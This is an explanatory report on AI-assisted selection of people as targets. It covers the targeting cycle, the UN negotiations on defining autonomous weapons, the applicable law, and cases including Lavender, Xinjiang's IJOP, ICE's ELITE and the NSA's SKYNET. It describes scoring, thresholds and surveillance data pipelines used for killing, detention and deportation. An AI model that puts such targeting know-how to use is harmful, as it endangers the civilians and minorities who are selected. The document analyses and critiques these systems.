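# Governing AI systems that select individual people as targets

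## What does it mean for an AI system to select a person as a target?

Target selection is the process of narrowing many candidates down to the particular person someone then acts against. Armies do it before an attack, and police forces, border agencies and intelligence services do it before an arrest, a deportation or a wiretap. For most of history people did this themselves, with informants, card files and maps, but software now does a growing part of it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, describes armed forces introducing AI into life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets, choosing what force to use and judging how much civilian harm an attack may cause.

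A person selected by such a process can be struck with a weapon, have their phone or computer hacked, be arrested or deported, or remain under surveillance. The software that produces the name may be much the same in all four cases, even though the consequences for the person differ enormously.

In a hypothetical case, a government agency holds the phone records of one million people. A system scores each person for resemblance to known members of an armed group and passes the 500 highest-scoring names to another office. That office could be a strike cell (a team that plans attacks), a hacking unit or a police squad, and the scores would be the same. The base rate is the share of the million people who belong to the group, and the system's precision is the share of the 500 flagged people who do. Because the system always passes on 500 names, at least 450 of them would be wrong if only 50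 of the million people belonged to the group.

### Selection as a gradual narrowing

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) argues that militaries select targets through a series of steps rather than in a single moment of choice. He bases this on NATO's joint targeting cycle, the alliance's written procedure for choosing what to attack. NATO's governing council first decides which categories of target the staff may consider. Analysts then look for people and objects of interest, describe them and enter them on a candidate list. Other staff check the quality of the intelligence, and then whether each candidate is a lawful target. Candidates that pass go onto a further list, which commanders rank and approve. Just before they fire, the troops who carry out the attack must still confirm that the person in front of them is the one on the list.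 When a target appears suddenly, the same steps apply in a shorter, less detailed form.

Targeting individual people involves five basic stages: assembling candidates, matching them to a profile, ranking them, approving some of them, and acting. Software can do some or all of the human work at each stage.

Assembling the candidates means deciding whose data to include and then collecting it. An official chose the million phone users, but software gathers their records and can merge them with camera footage, satellite images and intercepted messages. Sari calls this discovery work a prime use for machine learning because there is more material than analysts can read.

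Matching compares each candidate with a target profile, a stored description such as a face, a phone pattern or a heat signature. People still do a good deal before the software runs. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a short version of Sari's argument, lists choosing the criteria, building the profile and setting how confident a match must be. With machine learning, people can do even less. They supply examples of known members of a group, and the system works out which features those members share.

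Ranking puts the matches in order. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that such software influences which potential targets its users see. In the invented case, no human reviews 999,500 of the people, and whoever set the cut-off at 500 instead of 5,000 excluded 4,500 of them from review without looking at any of them.

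Sari thinks approval is harder to automate because judging whether a source is credible depends on context that can't easily be reduced to a formula. Software already helps, for instance by checking that a flagged phone is at the address on file, but Sari warns that such help can reduce the operator's decision to confirmation. Some actions against a target can be automated, such as a weapon using force or malicious code installing itself, but an arrest still takes officers.

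According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole sequence. He considers it unrealistic for now to expect a weapon in the field to do so, because it has far less computing power and intelligence to draw on than a headquarters. It is therefore usually more informative to ask which stages people kept for themselves, and what they did in them, than whether "the AI" or "a human" selected someone.

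### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that sensor readings and a generalised profile trigger the strike, so the user does not know in advance whom or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, but many governments do not. Sari agrees with those governments because a mine does not choose between possible targets.

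A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets but leaves any action against them to people. The system with the 500 names is a decision-support system regardless of which office receives the names.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on the limits users set beforehand (types of target, area and duration) and on a way to switch the weapon off. Safeguards for decision support depend on whether users can challenge or disregard a recommendation.

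That makes the human approver the only protection, and approvers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn a person into a "passive approver". Suppose one officer in the strike cell has to clear all 500 names in an eight-hour shift, which leaves just under a minute for each. A human would formally have selected every target, but the officer may have done no more than sign off on the ranking. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, see this as the reason to treat software that nominates targets separately from software that only processes intelligence. Both can make the same errors, but a nomination lets people offload the decision about who might die. The officer's case lacks meaningful human control, meaning human involvement that is informed and timely enough to determine,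 and answer for, who is targeted.

The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on configuration and orders as much as on the machine.

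### The dispute over "identify, select and engage"

Diplomats have spent years trying to write this line down. The forum is a UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the argument concerned three verbs and the words joining them. Sari traces the versions:

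| Text | Functions the system performs | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 conclusions | "identification, selection or engagement" | Autonomy in one function might suffice |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | Seems to reach some decision-support systems |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Drops the support clause |
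| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Treats identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | Requires all three |

Governments that favoured "and" worried that a broader definition would cover weapons they already use lawfully, such as homing missiles, while those that favoured "and/or" worried about loopholes. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets alone to meet the definition, its owner can escape it by leaving one of those functions to a person, and a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals might be enough. When the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored "identify" in December, the Chair tried to address the concern about loopholes by adding a sub-paragraph. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society newsletter on the talks, the aim was to prevent the added verb from narrowing the scope.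 A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, uses a broader definition that covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets.

Sari accepts that the rubber stamp is a real problem but thinks "or" is the wrong solution. Identifying and selecting both continue throughout the targeting cycle, so neither can be assigned entirely to a person or a machine. If people do all of the identifying or all of the selecting, they have in effect chosen the target beforehand, and the weapon only delivers the force. He would return to "select and engage", with selecting understood to include identifying. This fits the practice of targeting better than three verbs do, but it does not fully solve the rubber-stamp problem, because any formula that depends on human intervention still requires someone to judge whether a click counts as intervention.

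On the last day of the talks, in September 2026, the Chair recorded some understandings about the final characterisation, according to a United Nations transcript. Because of the words "is capable of", the characterisation covers a system based on what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A weapon with a switchable automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its crew normally leave the mode off. A system also counts if people set only the category of target and the machine finds the members. It does not count if the people planning the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group, such as a particular enemy formation. The Chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

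The strike cell could load the 500 names, with faces and phone identifiers, into drones that search for each person and attack. Under that wording, whether the characterisation covers the drones depends on how officers handled the list. If they examined the evidence on every name, they determined a specific group, and the drones fall outside the characterisation. If an officer forwarded the list unread, the drones are searching for whoever scored highest, which is in effect a category of people. The Chair's phrase about people who "have themselves determined" the group favours counting the drones in the unread case, but it does not settle how much officers must read to have determined the group.

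The characterisation also concerns only killing. In another United Nations transcript from the final session, Israel's delegate welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the draft because it kept that focus. None of the discussion covers the use of the same list by the hacking unit or the police squad.

### Selection by identity and selection by profile

Part of the trouble in Geneva was that delegates used "identify" in at least five senses, by Sari's count, ranging from a sensor detecting that something is there to a lawyer classifying it as a military objective. When the target is a person, the two senses that matter most are confirming that this is the individual somebody already chose and finding that an individual fits a stored description.

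In selection by identity, software helps to locate a person who has already been named, for example by her face or phone number. Selection by profile starts with a description of behaviour or appearance, and anyone who fits it becomes a candidate. The million phone users went through selection by profile. Once the 500 names exist, the strike cell or the police squad looks for each person by identity. A single operation can therefore use both, and the switch is easy to miss. The officer sees a name, a photograph and an address, which look like knowledge about an individual, even though the reason for suspicion is still that the person's calls resemble other people's.

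A system can misidentify a person in two ways. It can mistake one person for another, for example when a woman has given her old phone to her brother and he is now carrying it. It can also identify a person correctly but misclassify her, for example by labeling a landlord a member of the group because her tenants belong to it and call her about the rent. Checking the person's identity papers catches only the first mistake.

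The landlord's file lacks what lawyers outside armed conflict call individualised suspicion, which means grounds for acting against a person that concern that person, not only a group or pattern. The score is based on her own calls, so a defender of the system could argue that it does concern her. But the inference from those calls to membership rests on other people's records, and nothing in her own file supports it.

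### Which law applies

Humanitarian law is the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict. An armed conflict exists when states use armed force against each other, or when fighting between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups, is intense and prolonged enough. The law also covers military occupation. Riots, isolated attacks and ordinary crime are not armed conflict, however violent they are, and even in a country at war the law covers only conduct connected with the fighting. Unlike peacetime law, it permits killing enemy fighters because they are fighters. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Precautions in attack are the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, limit civilian harm and call off a mistaken attack. A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon,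 means or method of warfare, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions).

Human rights law protects people from abuse by states, in peace and, with adjustments, in war. It covers rights including life, liberty, privacy and fair trial. A state owes these rights to people under its jurisdiction, though governments disagree about how far that extends to people abroad. In peacetime the police may kill only as a last resort against a grave threat to life. During a war, courts generally look to humanitarian law to decide whether a battlefield killing was arbitrary, but human rights law still governs ordinary policing in the same country. The ICRC's paper therefore excludes the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement, whether or not it happens during an armed conflict. Human rights law alone governs a police squad that works through the 500 names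 in peacetime, while humanitarian law chiefly governs a strike cell that attacks the same people in an armed conflict. Which law governs the hacking unit depends on whether a conflict exists and whether the intrusion is part of it.

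## Which systems already pick out individual people?

Agencies that use software to select people rarely describe it, so most of what the public knows comes from insiders, leaked documents and court testimony. That evidence is good enough to trace three systems from their data to their consequences: Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and ELITE, which US immigration officers use. A fourth, the United Nations' passenger-screening software goTravel, does not yet contain AI, but the programme around it shows how one country's watchlist can affect people in another. In all four, a person still acts on the software's output before any harm occurs.

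### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. They described a program that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, down to the most junior, as potential bombing targets. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, holds a copy of the investigation (*‘Lavender’*, 2024).

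In Israel's earlier wars, the officers said, the army treated only senior commanders as "human targets", people it could kill at home with civilians around them. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find his address and phone, and find out when he was home. Officers could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, which was too many to check this way.

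Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list phone locations, call records, camera footage, payments and family ties among the inputs. After training on the records of known militants, the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, wrote that a "target machine" of this kind could raise a person's rating for reasons such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often.

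Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the technique in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, and believes the tool he presented was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Developers usually train a classifier on confirmed examples of both groups, here militants and civilians, but in positive-unlabelled learning only confirmed militants are labelled. The program searches everyone else, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants, for people who resemble the labelled group. Because the developers have no confirmed civilians to test it on, they must investigate a sample of the people it flags to learn what share are militants.

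The labels may have been applied too loosely. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Their calls look like civilians' calls, so a program trained on them will pick out more civilians, which is a reason to object even for someone who considered those employees and workers legitimate targets.

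Officers then set a cut-off score, and everyone above it became a potential target. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its size changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. His unit lowered the cut-off on days when it ran out of targets, and when the definition was broader, the program began to list police officers and civil defence staff. The 37,000 figure counts potential targets, not people attacked. The army denied that such a kill list existed.

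The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 misidentifications, but that estimate is unreliable. Sampling error is a minor problem, since it would be about three and a half percentage points either way for a sample of 300. The larger problem is that officers kept moving the threshold. People just above a lower threshold resemble known militants less, so lowering it probably reduces precision. The investigation also describes the check in two ways, once as testing affiliation with Hamas and once as testing membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government,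 so affiliation could cover many people who never fought.

B. said there was very little left for a human to do. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, mainly listening to whether the voice on the phone was male, since the armed wings have no women. This check would catch a militant who had given his phone to his wife but miss one who had given it to a son or brother, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Officers also estimated how many civilians an attack would kill. B. said he had "zero added value as a human", but he also defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that there is no time in war to build a case against every junior fighter, so the army has to accept some errors.

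### From a score to a family home

Officers still had to locate the people on the list. They entered names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, one source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that phone data cannot reliably show where a particular person is, especially in a war in which people lose, share and replace their phones.

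The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance could easily link each person to a house. Two of them said that, in the first weeks, the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Three said it used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save expensive ones. UN figures cited in the investigation show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. It is unknown how many of them died because Lavender had marked a relative. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

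Some of the bombs missed the intended person altogether, since officers did not always verify in real time that he was inside the house. Abraham and Szor's article *‘NAZA’* (2026) discusses their documentary film, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and report that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house.

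### The army's answer and the strength of the evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of civilian harm before each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that most of the munitions it uses in strikes are precision-guided.

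Much of this reply is compatible with the officers' story, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an army officer introduced as "Col. Yoav" said that a tool rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, and that his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold. He too said that people make the final decision. The army could answer that he was talking about a different tool, and Human Rights Watch also leaves that possibility open.

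All six of Abraham's sources are anonymous, and their accounts are not always consistent. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped to save munitions. Others said that permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said that the tracking of everyone it had marked began a few weeks after that. Four sources supported the figure of 37,000, but the 20 seconds came from one officer describing his own routine. The 24 soldiers in the film provide less independent confirmation than 24 new sources would, because Abraham interviewed them too and had already published some of their testimony in earlier reports.

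+972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The NZ Herald carried a report based on more than a dozen interviews, in which some people familiar with the army's practices said automation made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. On balance, the general account of a similarity score, an adjustable threshold and a thin review is well supported, partly by the army's own lecture, but the exact figures are much less certain.

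Critics also disagree with the army about the software's purpose. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems, as the officers describe them, exist to expand the list of targets rather than refine it. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) supports this reading with an exchange in the Israeli cabinet, first reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

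That total averages about 430 targets a day, roughly three times the rate of the 2014 Gaza war but well below the 750 a day of the first 48 hours. If Ben Daniel is right, AI kept replenishing a list that would otherwise have run out, so it could have mattered even without raising the initial pace. The army's total does not measure Lavender's output, because it also includes buildings and other objects, which a separate system called The Gospel helped to select.

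Even by its critics' account, Lavender is a decision-support system. Woodcock and Rehak place it at an early stage, before the systems that schedule attacks by aircraft, artillery, drones or ground troops. People set the threshold, chose whom to track and approved the strikes. The officers complained that these steps no longer involved a judgement about the individual.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

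The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and government records with information that officials collect on home visits, and sends police the names of people it flags as suspicious. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers use with the system. The app listed 36 types of people for officers to pay special attention to. It prompted them to record details such as whether someone used an unusual amount of electricity, had little contact with neighbours or habitually avoided the front door.

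An alert sends an officer to the person. The officer may question them and search their phone before reporting back through the app. Human involvement can take much longer than 20 seconds and include a face-to-face meeting, but it protects people only if the officer is looking for evidence of a crime. In Xinjiang, using a file-sharing app or having spent time abroad could be grounds for suspicion, so an officer might confirm every fact in an alert about someone who had done nothing wrong.

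The clearest numbers come from a leaked police bulletin in the China Cables, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent almost two-thirds of them (15,683) to internment camps, which the bulletin calls education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated, and the Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres that counter extremism.

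This is better evidence about outcomes than anything public on Lavender, because it links one week's alerts to what officials then did with the people named. But it covers only that week and does not show why officials let the remaining third go or put them under other measures.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared the IJOP with Lavender and four other systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Russia. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They had expected the features that enable repression to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found the same ones in both, in varying combinations. These features included pooling administrative data for policing and political punishment, encoding protected traits that identify vulnerable groups, and users not carrying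 out the required human oversight. They acknowledge that public information about covert systems is incomplete. They compare the systems' features, not their scale or effects, so the study does not equate a Dutch system with an internment programme.

The IJOP is a decision-support system too. It orders an investigation, and officials decide on detention.

### ELITE and ImmigrationOS in the United States

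Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, that the tool shows potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each of them, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address.

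Some of the addresses in ELITE come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Its records include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Other government agencies supply more addresses, according to the leaked manual published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Giving an address to see a doctor can therefore make a person easier to find.

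Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting, describes an app that shows officers a dossier on each person, with a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and an address score from 0 to 100. Officers can filter people by categories such as criminality and location, then draw a shape on a map to select everyone inside it.

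ELITE's score resembles Lavender's, but it estimates how likely a person is to live at an address, whereas Lavender's estimated how likely a person was to be a militant. Someone with a score of 95 could be a citizen whose immigration file is out of date, because the score doesn't measure whether the file is correct. An officer who reads it as a general measure of how good the lead is would be making a serious mistake.

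In a sworn deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said that agents had used the app to find "target-rich" areas. When officers go to one address for one person, the software has selected that person. But when they go to a neighbourhood because the map shows many candidates there, the risk extends to people whom no system selected, because officers meet them too and have to decide on the spot whom to stop.

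Much less is public about ICE's second Palantir project, ImmigrationOS. Fortune (2026) describes it as an AI platform to "track immigrants' movements", under a $30 million contract that runs through 2027. Procurement records link ELITE to a Palantir agreement worth $29.9 million, so the two projects may belong to the same contract. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered Fortune's request for comment on how the agency uses ELITE.

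A user guide, procurement records and testimony under oath are stronger evidence of what ELITE does than anonymous interviews, but they are little help in estimating how often it sends officers to the wrong address. ELITE is further from autonomous action than Lavender was, because it supplies leads for arrests that officers make in person. An officer can ask for papers at the door, and a mistaken arrest can at least be reversed.

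### Traveller screening and watchlists

Border agencies select people before they arrive. Airlines send governments passport details, known as Advance Passenger Information, and booking details, known as Passenger Name Records. Software compares these with watchlists, and an officer decides whether to question, refuse or arrest a passenger it flags. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism offers governments one such program, goTravel.

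Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch, reports that goTravel contains no AI, according to public information. The UN has indicated that the next version may, and private companies already offer border software that uses AI to generate risk profiles of travellers. This would be a significant change because a risk profile can flag travellers unknown to officials, while watchlist matching finds only people already listed.

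The Just Security article's main example is Azerbaijan, where goTravel was in trials but not yet live. The UN programme gave the country legal and legislative advice, and in 2022 it helped open a passenger information centre. Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists, including at least 25 journalists. The article accepts that goTravel did not directly contribute to this, but argues that the UN lent the government legitimacy and, citing Statewatch, that it helped build the surveillance infrastructure behind the repression. The article includes no reply from the UN office.

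The case against goTravel itself is weak so far, because the article identifies nobody whom the software selected and harmed. The article's concern about shared lists is stronger. When countries exchange watchlists automatically, a government that labels a journalist a terrorist can have her stopped at a border elsewhere, by an officer who may not know why she is listed. The UN programme leaves complaints to national redress systems.

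### Weapons that attack without further human intervention

Landmines aside, the question of whether any weapon has selected and attacked people unaided mostly concerns drones. Wood and colleagues distinguish "last mile targeting" from systems that remain autonomous throughout an engagement. In last-mile targeting, a person typically picks the target through the drone's camera, and software steers the final stretch, when jamming may cut the radio link. Such drones have become common in Ukraine. The drone can hit someone else if the software loses its lock, but a person made the original selection.

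The best-known possible case of a fully autonomous attack is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had "hunted down" retreating fighters using armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode, or identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had selected its own target. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

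In October 2023 the journalist David Hambling reported in New Scientist that the developers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, said it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Its targets were military vehicles such as tanks, which it identified by their shapes. Soldiers may well have been inside them, but the drone was not selecting individual people.

Neither account confirms that a drone found a person, selected him and attacked him without human help. Both are also several years old, and drones have improved so much since then that the accounts are a poor guide to the front in 2026. Confirmation would be hard to obtain because the same drone may operate with or without an operator's approval, and investigators who recover the wreckage may be unable to tell which. The proof would probably be in the operator's logs, which an army has little reason to release.

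## How often do these systems pick the wrong person?

Identity errors, in which a system mistakes one person for another, are easier to measure than status errors, in which it finds the right person but misclassifies them, like the landlord labelled a militant. Good face-matching systems now make few identity errors under good conditions. There is often no reliable record for checking a person's status, so publicly known error rates are mostly agencies' own judgements about people they already suspected.

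### Why status is harder to test than identity

Researchers test a face-matching program by giving it photographs without names and counting how often it pairs the right pictures. Because they already know who is in each photograph, the correct answers are not in dispute.

Checking whether a system correctly identified fighters requires a reliable list of who was one, and outsiders rarely have that. Members of armed groups hide their membership, lists go out of date, and lawyers disagree about whether a courier or a cook counts as a fighter. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy was based on the army's own judgement. Killing a person does not settle whether they were a fighter either, because an army that records everyone it kills from a target list as a militant will find no errors in its list.

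Some errors about a person's status are easy to catch. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, includes the case of a Baltimore student whom a surveillance system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun. Officers can check for a gun by searching him. Police can also compare the people a system flags with later court verdicts, although many suspects never reach a court. It is much harder to check whether someone belongs to a secret organisation.

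### Scores, thresholds and precision

Wherever an agency sets the threshold for a match, two errors remain possible. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to its face recognition tests, defines a rate for each. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody anyway. The miss rate is how often a search for someone who is in the database fails to return that person. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A better algorithm can reduce both, but an agency that has already bought its software can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

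A similarity score measures how alike the software found two photographs. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others one from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against reading any of these numbers as the probability that the photographs match. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* describes a case in which police arrested a 51-year-old man after a search returned a "93 percent match". Prosecutors filed no charges. An officer who took that figure to mean a 7% risk of error would have misread it.

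It is just as easy to confuse the false alarm rate with the share of flagged people who are innocent. To get from one to the other requires the base rate:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agency screens 10 million people to find the 1,000 who belong to a particular group. The system correctly flags 90% of the members, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, or about 10,000 people. Roughly one in twelve of the people flagged is therefore a member.

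| Search | True members | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million people; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| The same people with a higher threshold; catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| A list of 10,000 suspects; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5 | 99.9% |

The first and last rows describe the same software with the same error rates, but in the last row, earlier investigation had already produced a list on which half the people were members. In both cases, a vendor could truthfully say that the system clears 99.9% of innocent people. A buyer who heard only that would not know whether to expect 8% of the names it flags to be right or nearly all of them. The middle row shows the effect of a stricter threshold. Precision improves fourfold, but the agency now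 misses half the people it was looking for, and two-thirds of the names flagged are still wrong.

### SKYNET

The best public example of mass screening by phone records is more than a decade old. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, about finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* describes how analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers and searched about 55 million others for people who travelled and made calls in similar ways.

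The analysts used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They hid one of the seven couriers, trained the program to tell the other six from randomly chosen Pakistani phone users, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They repeated this for each courier. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from agency reports that contained the word "courier", filtered for "interesting" travel patterns, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

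Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* multiplied the first rate by 55 million and got about 99,000 wrong names. The second rate gives about 4,400. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which is not in the slides. If there were 200 and the program found half of them, precision would be 0.1% at the first rate and about 2% at the second. Even the improved version would have been useful only for deciding whom to investigate.

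These rates are also less precise than they look. The miss rate is based on only seven couriers, so a single courier changes it by 14 percentage points. The analysts assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to a non-target, which shows that they had no list of people known to be innocent. This assumption probably had little effect on the false alarm rate, because couriers are so rare. Adding the extra examples did not improve every measure, since the hidden couriers then ranked slightly lower on average.

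To check the program outside the laboratory, the analysts counted how many of its highest-ranked phones the agency had already "tasked", or ordered to be monitored. The improved program put six tasked phones in its top 100, 46 times the 0.13 expected in a random hundred. This is decent evidence that the program found people who interested the agency, but much weaker evidence that it found couriers. The agency had also chosen the extra training phones from its own reports, so the program may partly have learned to reproduce the agency's existing suspicions. The slides don't show who owned the other 94 phones.

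It can be hard to establish whether a system picked the wrong person, as the case of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad, shows. According to Privacy SOS, a top-secret briefing on the tracking of couriers singled him out and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. The dispute is over whether he was a member, not over his identity. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well leave the same phone records as someone who carries their messages.

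The slides do not support some readers' conclusion that the program had killed thousands of innocent people. They describe "preliminary" findings and mention no strikes. Popular Science pointed out that they might date from 2011 or 2012, and that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined the method or dropped it. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* examined the claim about deaths after Ars Technica quoted a data scientist who called the agency's method "ridiculously optimistic". Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the magazine that random forests are a good algorithm.

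### Facial recognition in the laboratory

Face matching has improved greatly since then. Developers submit algorithms to NIST, which tests them on large collections of photographs of people whose identities it already knows. The French-owned vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in most of the latest scenarios, including searches of police mugshots in a database of 12 million people. Its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. IDEMIA is advertising its best results, but other firms have improved too. In a recent talk, Patrick Grother of NIST described broad, lasting gains between 2017 and 2026, and listed the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

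An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's demographic test searches for 654,431 people in a database of about 350,000, grouped by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the larger gap comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has more chances to resemble a stranger. But that is only about 3.4 times as many women, so most of the 200-fold gap comes from the algorithm. NIST cautions that the figures do not carry over to other databases, but they do show that an agency's choice of software can greatly affect the people it searches.

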